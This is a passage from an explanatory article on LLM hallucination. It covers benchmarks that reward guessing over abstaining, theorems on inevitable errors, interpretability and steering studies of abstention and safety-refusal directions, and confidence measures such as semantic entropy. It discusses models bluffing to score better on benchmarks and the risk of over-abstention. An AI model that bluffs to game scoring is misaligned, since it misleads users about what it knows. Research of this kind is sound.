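The same thing happens with real models. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and hardly ever declined. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the remaining 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

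To see how common this scoring is, the researchers examined ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that featured on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert-level questions. The exception was WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points and a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest abstention may still score below a partly invented answer. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but developers report results on many of them when they release a model. Many benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept a long wrong answer as right and so further reward bluffing.

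### Stating the penalty in the question

Examiners have long deducted points for errors. OpenAI proposes telling the model about the deduction by adding an instruction to each question that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then sets out the points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2. The formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version.) No single penalty suits every use. Stating the threshold lets one model do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains, whereas under a hidden threshold a cautious model does well with one penalty and badly with another.

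The researchers want the main benchmarks to use this scoring, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. They tested whether it would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The scores below are averages per question, without and with the safeguard.

| Model | No scoring rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
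|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who wants a high leaderboard rank would leave it out. When the question states the penalty for errors, the safeguard helps every model. The small gains in the middle column are weaker evidence than they seem, because the safeguard never abstains there and only picks the better of two answers. Penalizing errors also matters more than stating the penalty, since the safeguard raised all four scores when each error lost 1 point, even if the question didn't mention the rule.

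### What the impossibility theorems assume

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) groups several mathematical results as a "theoretical ceiling" on reliability. Each depends on an assumption that an abstaining system need not meet, so the results do not prove that hallucination is inevitable, although some writers conclude that it is.

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier form of the once-seen bound, which assumes that a model writes without a prompt and does not allow for abstaining. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this version also uses the training source as its only standard of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces any statement that Wikipedia lacks, presumably even a true one. The newer proof adds prompts and abstentions but still needs δ to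 be small, which is what "calibrated" means here.

A model can abstain without violating the bound because abstaining increases δ. Suppose that in the example of 1,000 people, the model says "I don't know" about the 200 birthdays it hasn't learned, and so makes no errors. All of its output now lies above the threshold, but only 80% of the source text does, so δ is 0.2 and the bound drops below zero. The model no longer imitates the text, but it can still be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense. The title's claim is therefore about imitation, and it doesn't mean that a model with accurate confidence has to hallucinate.

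Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved in 2024 that no computable model can learn every "ground truth", meaning every computable rule that assigns right answers to questions. In a simple version of their proof, which uses diagonalisation, we number all the models and all the questions, then choose the right answer to question *n* so that it differs from the answers of models 1 to *n*. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. The argument assumes that the truth can be any such rule, however contrived, and that a model must match it on every question. "I don't know" counts as a mismatch, because otherwise a model that always abstained would be a counterexample.

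A third line of work (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024; Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2025) studies a trade-off between *consistency* (never producing an invalid statement) and *breadth* (being able to produce all the valid ones). The model is given valid examples from an unknown language and must generalize from them. The examples may fit both a larger language and a smaller one. Generalizing to the larger one risks invalid statements, while keeping to the smaller one may leave out valid ones. For broad classes of languages, no model can have both consistency and breadth. But a chatbot doesn't have to produce every true birthday, so it can give up breadth by abstaining and stay consistent.

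OpenAI makes the same point with a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it can't do most of what people want from a chatbot. None of these theorems determines how many more questions a system could answer while remaining as reliable.

### Would better scoring be enough?

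Yona and colleagues doubt that incentives are the main obstacle. They conjecture that models can't distinguish their errors from their knowledge well enough to abstain without withholding many correct answers. In their simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. They argue that developers usually won't accept that loss, so models keep answering. Penalizing errors would make the loss acceptable in some uses, but would not reduce it.

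The *Nature* experiment partly supports them. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a model that declined every question would have beaten them. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Hackaday raised a related worry that rewarding "I don't know" in training could produce a model that says nothing else. Under a penalty of t/(1 − t), such a model scores zero and loses to any model that answers only when its confidence is above the threshold t. But if a model's confidence is poor and the penalty is high, abstaining on every question may be the best policy it can learn.

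Stated penalties are also artificial because, as Kalai and colleagues concede, users rarely specify a confidence threshold. A model could therefore learn to abstain when a question states a penalty but still guess in ordinary conversation.

Human approval may also encourage guessing. A commenter on Hackaday's article suggested that people who grade a model's answers will accept any plausible date for a software release because they don't know the real one. Users might also prefer a chatbot that always has an answer. The commenter gave no data, and WildBench's grading instructions are only indirect evidence. But if the suggestion is right, changing how benchmarks are scored would remove only part of the incentive to guess, because developers also train models on human ratings.

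### Is it really guessing?

The pretraining argument holds even if a model, unlike a student who guesses, neither knows that it is unsure nor hopes for a point. The model spreads its probability over the 365 dates in a year because that fits the training text, and the software draws one. The scoring argument holds even if the model does not understand that it is being tested, as long as developers keep the versions that score well.

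Language models sometimes appear to hold back a guess until they are told to give one. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only right answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess, the share of SimpleQA questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of questions, and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. About 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without that instruction, so the model had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

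The word "guess" fits less well when a model gives the same false answer every time with high confidence. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge will fix them. An incentive to abstain when unsure doesn't prevent these errors, because the model isn't unsure. The three dates the model gave for Kalai's birthday, by contrast, were guesses, even though the prompt had asked for a date only if the model knew it.

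### What benchmark makers and laboratories have changed

Recording abstentions in a benchmark doesn't necessarily change which results developers advertise. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and described the ideal as many correct answers with few incorrect ones. Kalai and colleagues note that developers often quote plain accuracy on SimpleQA, and cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

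Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that awards 1 point for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. According to Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis reports how often models hallucinate as well as how often they are right in its AA-Omniscience benchmark, which it updated in November 2026. Rojas (2026) reported in December, in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, that Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time. The exam therefore rewards consistency on questions a model can answer, which is a different skill from admitting it doesn't know.

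## Does a model use an internal sense of confidence when it decides whether to answer?

Better scoring rewards a model for abstaining when it is likely to be wrong. A model can only learn this if something inside it differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't, and Marcus argues that nothing does. Researchers can test this by measuring a model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token, and looking for a pattern that appears when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. They can also change the activations while the model runs and see whether it answers more or less often. This second test is stronger, because activations may contain information that has no effect on the reply.

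### A default of not answering

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They trained a second network to approximate the model's computations using 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then traced how features promote or suppress one another as the model produces a particular reply.

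In one prompt, the researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about anyone of that name and replied that it could not find a record of him. But when they dropped the chat format and gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". They attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which trains the model not to guess when it replies as an assistant.

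The traces suggest that the chat format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Unfamiliar names activate these features more strongly. When a user asks about Michael Jordan, features that respond to well-known people and to questions with known answers appear to suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, and on occasion chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Underspecified" instead of a sport. However, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the researchers had to push features far beyond their normal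 levels to get interesting effects. They think they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method also gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are successes.

This circuit responds to whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model has learned the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, Haiku responded that it could not name one with confidence. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active in the Karpathy case, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. Invented birthdays may have a similar cause, since a model can recognise a researcher's name without having learned the birthday.

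*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) had already found signals for familiar and unfamiliar names in a much smaller open model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. A follow-up on the same model, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found that altering these signals also worked in Arabic, even when the model had its facts wrong, as when it confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. So a circuit of this kind can stop a model from inventing facts about names it doesn't recognize, but it can't detect a false belief about something famous.

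### From confidence to abstention

A model could do better by using its confidence in the particular answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models do this in a four-phase experiment at Google DeepMind. They made SimpleQA's short factual questions multiple-choice, each with one right option and three wrong ones written by a language model. The main experiment used 1,000 questions and four models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

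In the first phase, the models had to pick one of the four options. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability of the option it chose, rescaled using a separate 1,000 questions. The chance to abstain could not have influenced this measure. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. GPT-4o now got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. To see what drove these decisions, the researchers fitted the formula

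P(abstain) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bC)),

where C is the confidence measured in the first phase. For GPT-4o, b was −4.87, which means that near the midpoint a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence made abstaining about 12 points less likely. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of each alternative they tried: how hard the question was on average, how closely it matched Wikipedia text, and what kind of question it was. (They put GPT-4o's point of indifference at 77% confidence, although the coefficients they print for the confidence-only formula give 56%.)

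The alternatives were fairly weak. The Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions, and the researchers scored those as zero. They also didn't measure how familiar the model was with the names in each question, the factor that mattered in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

GPT-4o's decisions to abstain also followed its confidence only loosely. Abstaining on more than half the questions raised its accuracy on the rest only from 64% to 69%. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it declined about 337 questions it had got right in the first phase and 229 it had got wrong, or 53% of its right answers and 63% of its wrong ones. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than its decisions did, with an AUROC of 0.90. If it had declined its 566 least confident answers instead, about 94% of the others would have been right, assuming that confidence scores for right and wrong answers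 follow bell curves of equal width.

The set-up may explain some of this. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had one. GPT-4o may have been responding partly to that warning. The multiple-choice format also makes confidence easier to measure than in conversation, where a model has to produce the answer itself and can be unsure of the wording as well as the facts. Some of the wrong options were also absurd, such as "Golden Gate" for a question about who received an engineering award in 2010.

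The researchers tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of questions, which left little to analyse. Their conclusions therefore apply to models that abstain fairly often under such a prompt, not to language models in general.

### Raising and lowering confidence

In the third phase, the researchers altered the confidence signal itself to test whether confidence affects abstention, since a correlation between the two doesn't show causation. They used *activation steering*, adding a fixed set of numbers, called a vector, to a model's activations as it processes a prompt. This requires access to the model's internals, so they did it with Gemma 3 27B and not GPT-4o.

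To build the vector, the researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining, and 25 on which it had almost no preference between the two. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's to get a "high confidence" vector, and reversed its sign to get a "low confidence" one. They then scaled each vector to a few per cent of the size of the model's normal activations and added it at one layer while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

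Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The effect was largest around the middle of the network, at layer 31 of 62.

This is good evidence that the vector controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence, because the researchers chose the two groups partly by how likely Gemma was to pick option 5, the abstain option. A vector that only made option 5 more or less attractive would have had the same effect. To address this, the researchers used a statistical analysis to attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5 had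 the highest probability. Moving probability away from option 5 is therefore almost the same as abstaining less, and the 67% follows largely from how they defined the shift. A vector built from the first phase, which had no abstain option, would have been a cleaner test.

Steering also affected how often Gemma answered much more than how well it chose which questions to answer. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% when it answered a third of them and 53.7% when it answered 93%.

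### Following a stated threshold

In the fourth phase, the prompt told each model to rate its confidence silently and to abstain if this fell below a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100%. They summarised each model with a straight line,

T₅₀ = aC + b,

where T₅₀ is the threshold at which a model with confidence C is equally likely to answer or abstain. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a = 1 and b = 0. For GPT-4o, a was 1.80 and b was −97.6. The lines for all four models give these values, leaving out an adjustment for question difficulty:

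| Model | Abstention rate in the second phase | T₅₀ at 60% confidence | T₅₀ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule-follower | – | 60% | 80% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 55% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 37% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 41% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 10% | 46% |

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence affected its decisions about as much as the threshold did. But it was far too cautious. At 60% confidence, it abstained about half the time even when the prompt set the threshold at only 10%. DeepSeek came close to following the rule, which shows that a language model can do so, at least on a multiple-choice quiz.

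Gemma's result depends on the wording of the instruction. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's result therefore shows what it can do under a favourable prompt.

Smaller models may not apply a stated confidence threshold at all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary short-answer questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Abstention was already too common to rise much, but without the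 line the rate fell by 5.5 points as the threshold went up, when it should have risen. Some models also declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with applying the threshold to an unchanged level of confidence.

Poor estimates of their own accuracy don't fully explain why these models barely responded to the threshold. Moon showed them their own answer, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but the threshold still had little effect on whether they answered questions when they weren't given the probability. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally did abstain more at higher stated thresholds, though not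 enough. Size or training seems to make a difference, but the studies used different questions and prompts, so they can't show which.

### Signals that do not reach the reply

Even if a model's activations distinguish questions the model can answer from those it can't, its replies may not reflect the difference. Researchers look for this information with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, a probe can distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds. Yet the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 27.4% of the answerable ones. Some of the answerable questions were probably too hard for the model, so declining them was not always a mistake. The two kinds of question also came from different sources, so the probe may partly detect differences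 in writing style.

Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, found a similar gap in Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They chose Pythia because its training text is public, which let them check whether a name appears in it. They paired the names of real people, companies and products with invented names of a similar kind. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, a probe could distinguish real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9. The models still completed sentences such as "X was born in" with a specific place whether or not X existed.

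The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a cooperative speaker says as much as is useful but only what they have grounds for. Someone who knows only that Allan Peiper is an Australian cyclist can say he was born in Australia without naming a state. Srinivas and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to vaguer but correct endings, such as "his hometown", with those they gave to specific wrong ones. The smaller models gave higher probabilities to the vague endings, but the larger ones gave higher probabilities to the specific wrong ones.

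This is limited evidence about chatbots, because Pythia models have had only pretraining. Claude 3.5 Haiku also invented a sport for Michael Batkin when it was only continuing a sentence. Together, the two studies suggest that pretraining is enough to produce a signal for unfamiliar names, but that post-training has to connect that signal to the decision to answer.

The connection between a model's confidence and its answer can also exist but have the wrong cut-off. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that said "yes" whenever it was asked whether something was valid, so its accuracy was no better than chance. Yet its score for "yes" exceeded its score for "no" by more in valid cases than in invalid ones. The reply never changed because "yes" always scored higher. Fitting one new cut-off to the scores raised accuracy to 81%, without looking deeper inside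 the model. A developer with a few labelled examples and access to the scores can easily make this repair, but a user who sees only the reply can't.

### Abstention and safety refusal inside the model

If a model used the same internal signal to abstain and to refuse harmful requests, safety training might make it decline more often without making it better at recognising what it doesn't know. Researchers can compare the two behaviours by finding a *direction* for each, which is the average difference in activations between prompts that should trigger the behaviour and prompts that should not. Steering the model by adding either direction to its activations should make it decline more often, and subtracting the direction should make it decline less often.

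Itai and colleagues computed steering directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests, using 64 pairs of prompts for each. The prompts in each pair differed only in the phrase that gave grounds for declining, so that differences in topic or style would not distort the result. In Qwen3-4B, steering in the middle layers changed how often the model declined in all three cases. For example, when asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the model confidently gave a wrong date without steering, but asked which bill the user meant once the ambiguity direction was added.

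The three directions have little in common, but they probably overlap slightly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranges from 0.09 to 0.19, while two random directions in a model of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The overlap also affects behaviour. Subtracting the direction for harmful requests led the model to invent an actress for a film character who does not exist, but subtracting the direction for ambiguity hardly affected safety refusals.

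Lim and colleagues searched three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters for a direction common to three other grounds for abstaining: missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and false premises. A single shared direction captured 55% to 67% of what the three separate directions contained. Adding it made the models abstain on 88% to 93% of ordinary trivia questions they had previously answered, although the researchers had used no trivia to build it. A random direction of the same strength had little effect on the benchmarks used to build the shared direction.

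Steering with the two directions also produced differently worded refusals. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of any such person if the abstention direction was added. With the safety direction added, it replied "I can't provide information on that." Across the three models, 87% to 96% of valid replies under abstention steering cited a lack of knowledge or a faulty question, and nearly all replies under safety steering cited harm or policy. The two directions are not fully separate, because subtracting the abstention direction also weakened safety refusals.

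*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a dominant direction, and that the features specific to each emerge sharply only in the final layers. This fits the idea that a model has a general tendency to withhold an answer and that the reason is specified later. Itai and colleagues found much less overlap, perhaps because they matched their prompts differently and tested other models. In both studies the two kinds of refusal overlap only partly, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

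### What counts as a mechanism?

Some of the disagreement comes from the word *metacognition*, which psychologists use for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have no agreed definition of it for language models and reach conflicting conclusions about whether models have it. The survey distinguishes monitoring, such as judging how uncertain an answer is, from control, which means acting on that judgement.

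A probe can provide evidence of something like monitoring, but not of control. Steering can show that a pattern of activations affects whether a model answers, but the pattern may have nothing to do with uncertainty. For example, the steered model wrongly denied that the question about Caesar and Antony had a correct answer, when Cleopatra had children with both men. Steering made the model withhold an answer without giving it better grounds for doing so. A model uses confidence in the full sense only if an internal signal is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, and changing that signal changes whether the model answers.

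By this standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a real mechanism for abstaining, but it depends heavily on familiarity. The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues come closer to showing that a model uses confidence itself. They measured confidence before offering a way to abstain, and it predicted later abstention. Either result is enough to reject the claim that language models have no internal basis for declining to answer. The results don't show that a model can explain its decision accurately, and Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribes even how it does simple arithmetic.

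How far these findings apply to current models depends on the type of claim. One clear example in an older model is enough to show that next-token prediction doesn't rule out such a mechanism, and results from newer models can't change that. Rates and thresholds are much less likely to carry over, since even models of similar age can differ widely. With the same prompt and questions, Llama 3.1 70B abstained 4% of the time and DeepSeek 82%.

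Failures in small models are the least safe findings to generalise. Moon's models ignored a threshold that larger models follow at least in part, and Pythia lacks the post-training that seems to make Haiku decline to answer. Reasoning models complicate this further because they can write about their uncertainty before they answer. Itai and colleagues found that steering had nearly the same effects on Qwen3-4B whether or not it reasoned first, with a correlation of 0.94 between the abstention rates in the two modes. But Qwen3-4B is small, and its chain of thought gives it far less chance to check an answer than a frontier model has with hours of reasoning and a search engine.

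## How well can confidence separate right answers from wrong ones?

A signal can affect whether a model answers without reliably indicating whether the answer is right. Abstaining when confidence is low helps only if confidence is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers have four main ways to get a confidence score, and some separate right answers from wrong ones much better than others.

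### Where the number comes from

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested this measure in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using multiple-choice questions with lettered options so that a model could choose an answer with a single token. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated in this format. It did worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because it was biased against choosing it. Models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, because this training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. A single fixed rescaling largely corrected this on three sets of questions.

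The probability of a free-text answer is harder to interpret. It is the product of many token probabilities, so it falls as the answer gets longer, and the probability of a right answer is split among all its paraphrases. Kadavath and colleagues avoided these problems with a method called *P(True)*. For example, if a model answers that James Monroe was the third president of the United States, a second prompt repeats the question and the proposed answer, then offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model gives to option A. The method worked better on short answers when the second prompt also listed five of the model's own attempts, which might include the right answer, "Thomas Jefferson", twice. The list helped less with code and long mathematical solutions.

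A user who sees only text can ask the model to state a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the numbers have often been poor. In the multiple-choice experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. (That range doesn't fit the 0.90 they give for GPT-4o. If the lower figures are right, GPT-4o's confidence would screen out far fewer errors than the higher one implies.)

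Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a test at Carnegie Mellon University in which people and older chatbots estimated their scores before and after a task. People who had overestimated their scores partly corrected their estimates afterwards. Google's Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated its score at 14.4.

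The fourth method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and check whether the answers agree.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known version of this method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested at Oxford. It has three steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the question.
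2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy −Σ p ln p over the groups.

If a developer can't see the probabilities, the share of samples in each group will do instead, with similar results.

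Suppose nine of ten answers give someone's birth month as March and one gives June. The groups have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.33. If four answers give March, three give June and three give October, the entropy is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361 = 1.09. A system that abstains when entropy is above 0.7 would answer only in the first case.

The software can group answers incorrectly. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

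Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of task and model. The average was 0.69 for entropy computed without this grouping, 0.70 for P(True), and 0.69 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The gain from grouping is consistent with the idea that uncertainty about wording often obscures uncertainty about facts. However, the tests used open models from 2023 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and P(True) seemed to improve with size, so the ranking of methods may not hold for current models.

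This method cannot detect an error that a model repeats every time, because all ten answers form one group with p = 1 and the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues present the method only as a test for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next.

Models repeat their wrong answers often enough to matter. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then sampled three more answers to each question. All three extra samples repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. A system that released only unanimous answers would have released those six wrong answers.

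### Why calibration is not enough

Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that states 60% confidence every time and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its errors.

Some models' stated confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to match answers to authors of different ages and to state their confidence. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 5.2, so it was almost no help in judging any particular answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Guessing an author's age is an unusual task, though, and confidence may work better when there is a fact to recall.

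Confidence that is poorly calibrated but still separates right answers from wrong ones is easier to repair than the reverse. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1's confidence differed from its accuracy by 33 percentage points on average, yet its AUROC was 0.81. When Kumaran and colleagues rescaled their models' stated confidence, the average calibration error fell from 16–27 percentage points to about 3 or less, but rescaling could not raise the AUROC.

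### The cost in right answers

Yona and colleagues base their argument on this limit. They cite studies in which AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. These include the semantic entropy results, a medical test in which GPT-4 reached 0.79 at best, and biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, where AUROC was 0.68 to 0.72. The team then asks how many right answers a system with an AUROC in this range would have to withhold to avoid most of its errors.

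Their simulation has 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. It draws confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, which gives an AUROC of 0.71, and then rescales the scores until calibration is almost perfect. In this simulation, cutting errors from 25% to 5% means losing 52% of the right answers. They put the loss at about 28% for an AUROC of 0.85 and at under 5% for 0.95.

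The 5% target is more lenient than it sounds, because it counts errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Out of 1,000 questions, the system would release about 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so 12% of its answers would be wrong. Reducing that share to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers under the chosen distributions, although this result depends heavily on their shape near the top of the scale.

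With perfect ranking, no right answers would be lost. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum share of questions a system must decline to cut its error rate from μ to α among the answers it releases:

(μ − α)/(1 − α).

To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by declining to answer, a model must decline at least 0.20/0.95, or 21%, of questions. It can reach this minimum only if every answer it declines would have been wrong. Any further declines are due to imperfect confidence.

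The AUROC range comes from measurements, mainly on models from 2023 and 2024. The percentages of lost answers come from a simulation, and a different pair of distributions with the same AUROC would give different losses. The claim that language models inherently can't separate truths from errors is a conjecture. The measurements make it plausible, but low scores in old models don't rule out higher scores in other models.

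### Do larger models do better?

Several results from 2026 fit the conjecture. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models to answer 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions and state their confidence. AUROC ranged from 0.50 (chance) for Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. It rose from 0.71 to 0.80 between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, then stayed flat through 4.7 while accuracy kept improving. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) found a similar plateau in open models, at about 0.73 to 0.83 for most sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

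A higher AUROC doesn't always mean a model has got better at judging its own answers. Gemma's rose from 0.57 to 0.77 between two generations mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had confidently got wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 fixed fewer of its predecessor's confident errors but was less confident in those that remained. Yona and colleagues draw the same distinction between a model learning more facts and recognising the limits of its knowledge, and argue that most gains so far have come from learning more facts.

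Other results weaken the conjecture. In the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5, close to or above the level at which Yona and colleagues expect the loss of right answers to become negligible. But DeepSeek made only nine errors, so moving one of them from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower its AUROC by 0.11. The trivia questions were also fairly easy, since both models got over 90% right.

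*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) has far more data. It tested decision models, which give each option a probability, on about 1,270 questions:

| Model | AUROC | Answers with at least 90% confidence | Error rate among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 0.90 | 69% | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.90 | 77% | 2.7% |
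| Clef | 0.87 | 65% | 3.4% |
| Mercury Decide | 0.87 | 82% | 7.4% |
| Solar Decide | 0.81 | 80% | 10.8% |
| Kev 4B | 0.78 | 16% | 3.0% |

GPT-6 Luna Decisions could answer three-quarters of the questions with fewer than 3% of its answers wrong, which would make it useful by most standards. Clef and Mercury Decide have the same AUROC but quite different error rates at this cut-off, so AUROC alone doesn't show how well a system will perform at the threshold a user needs.

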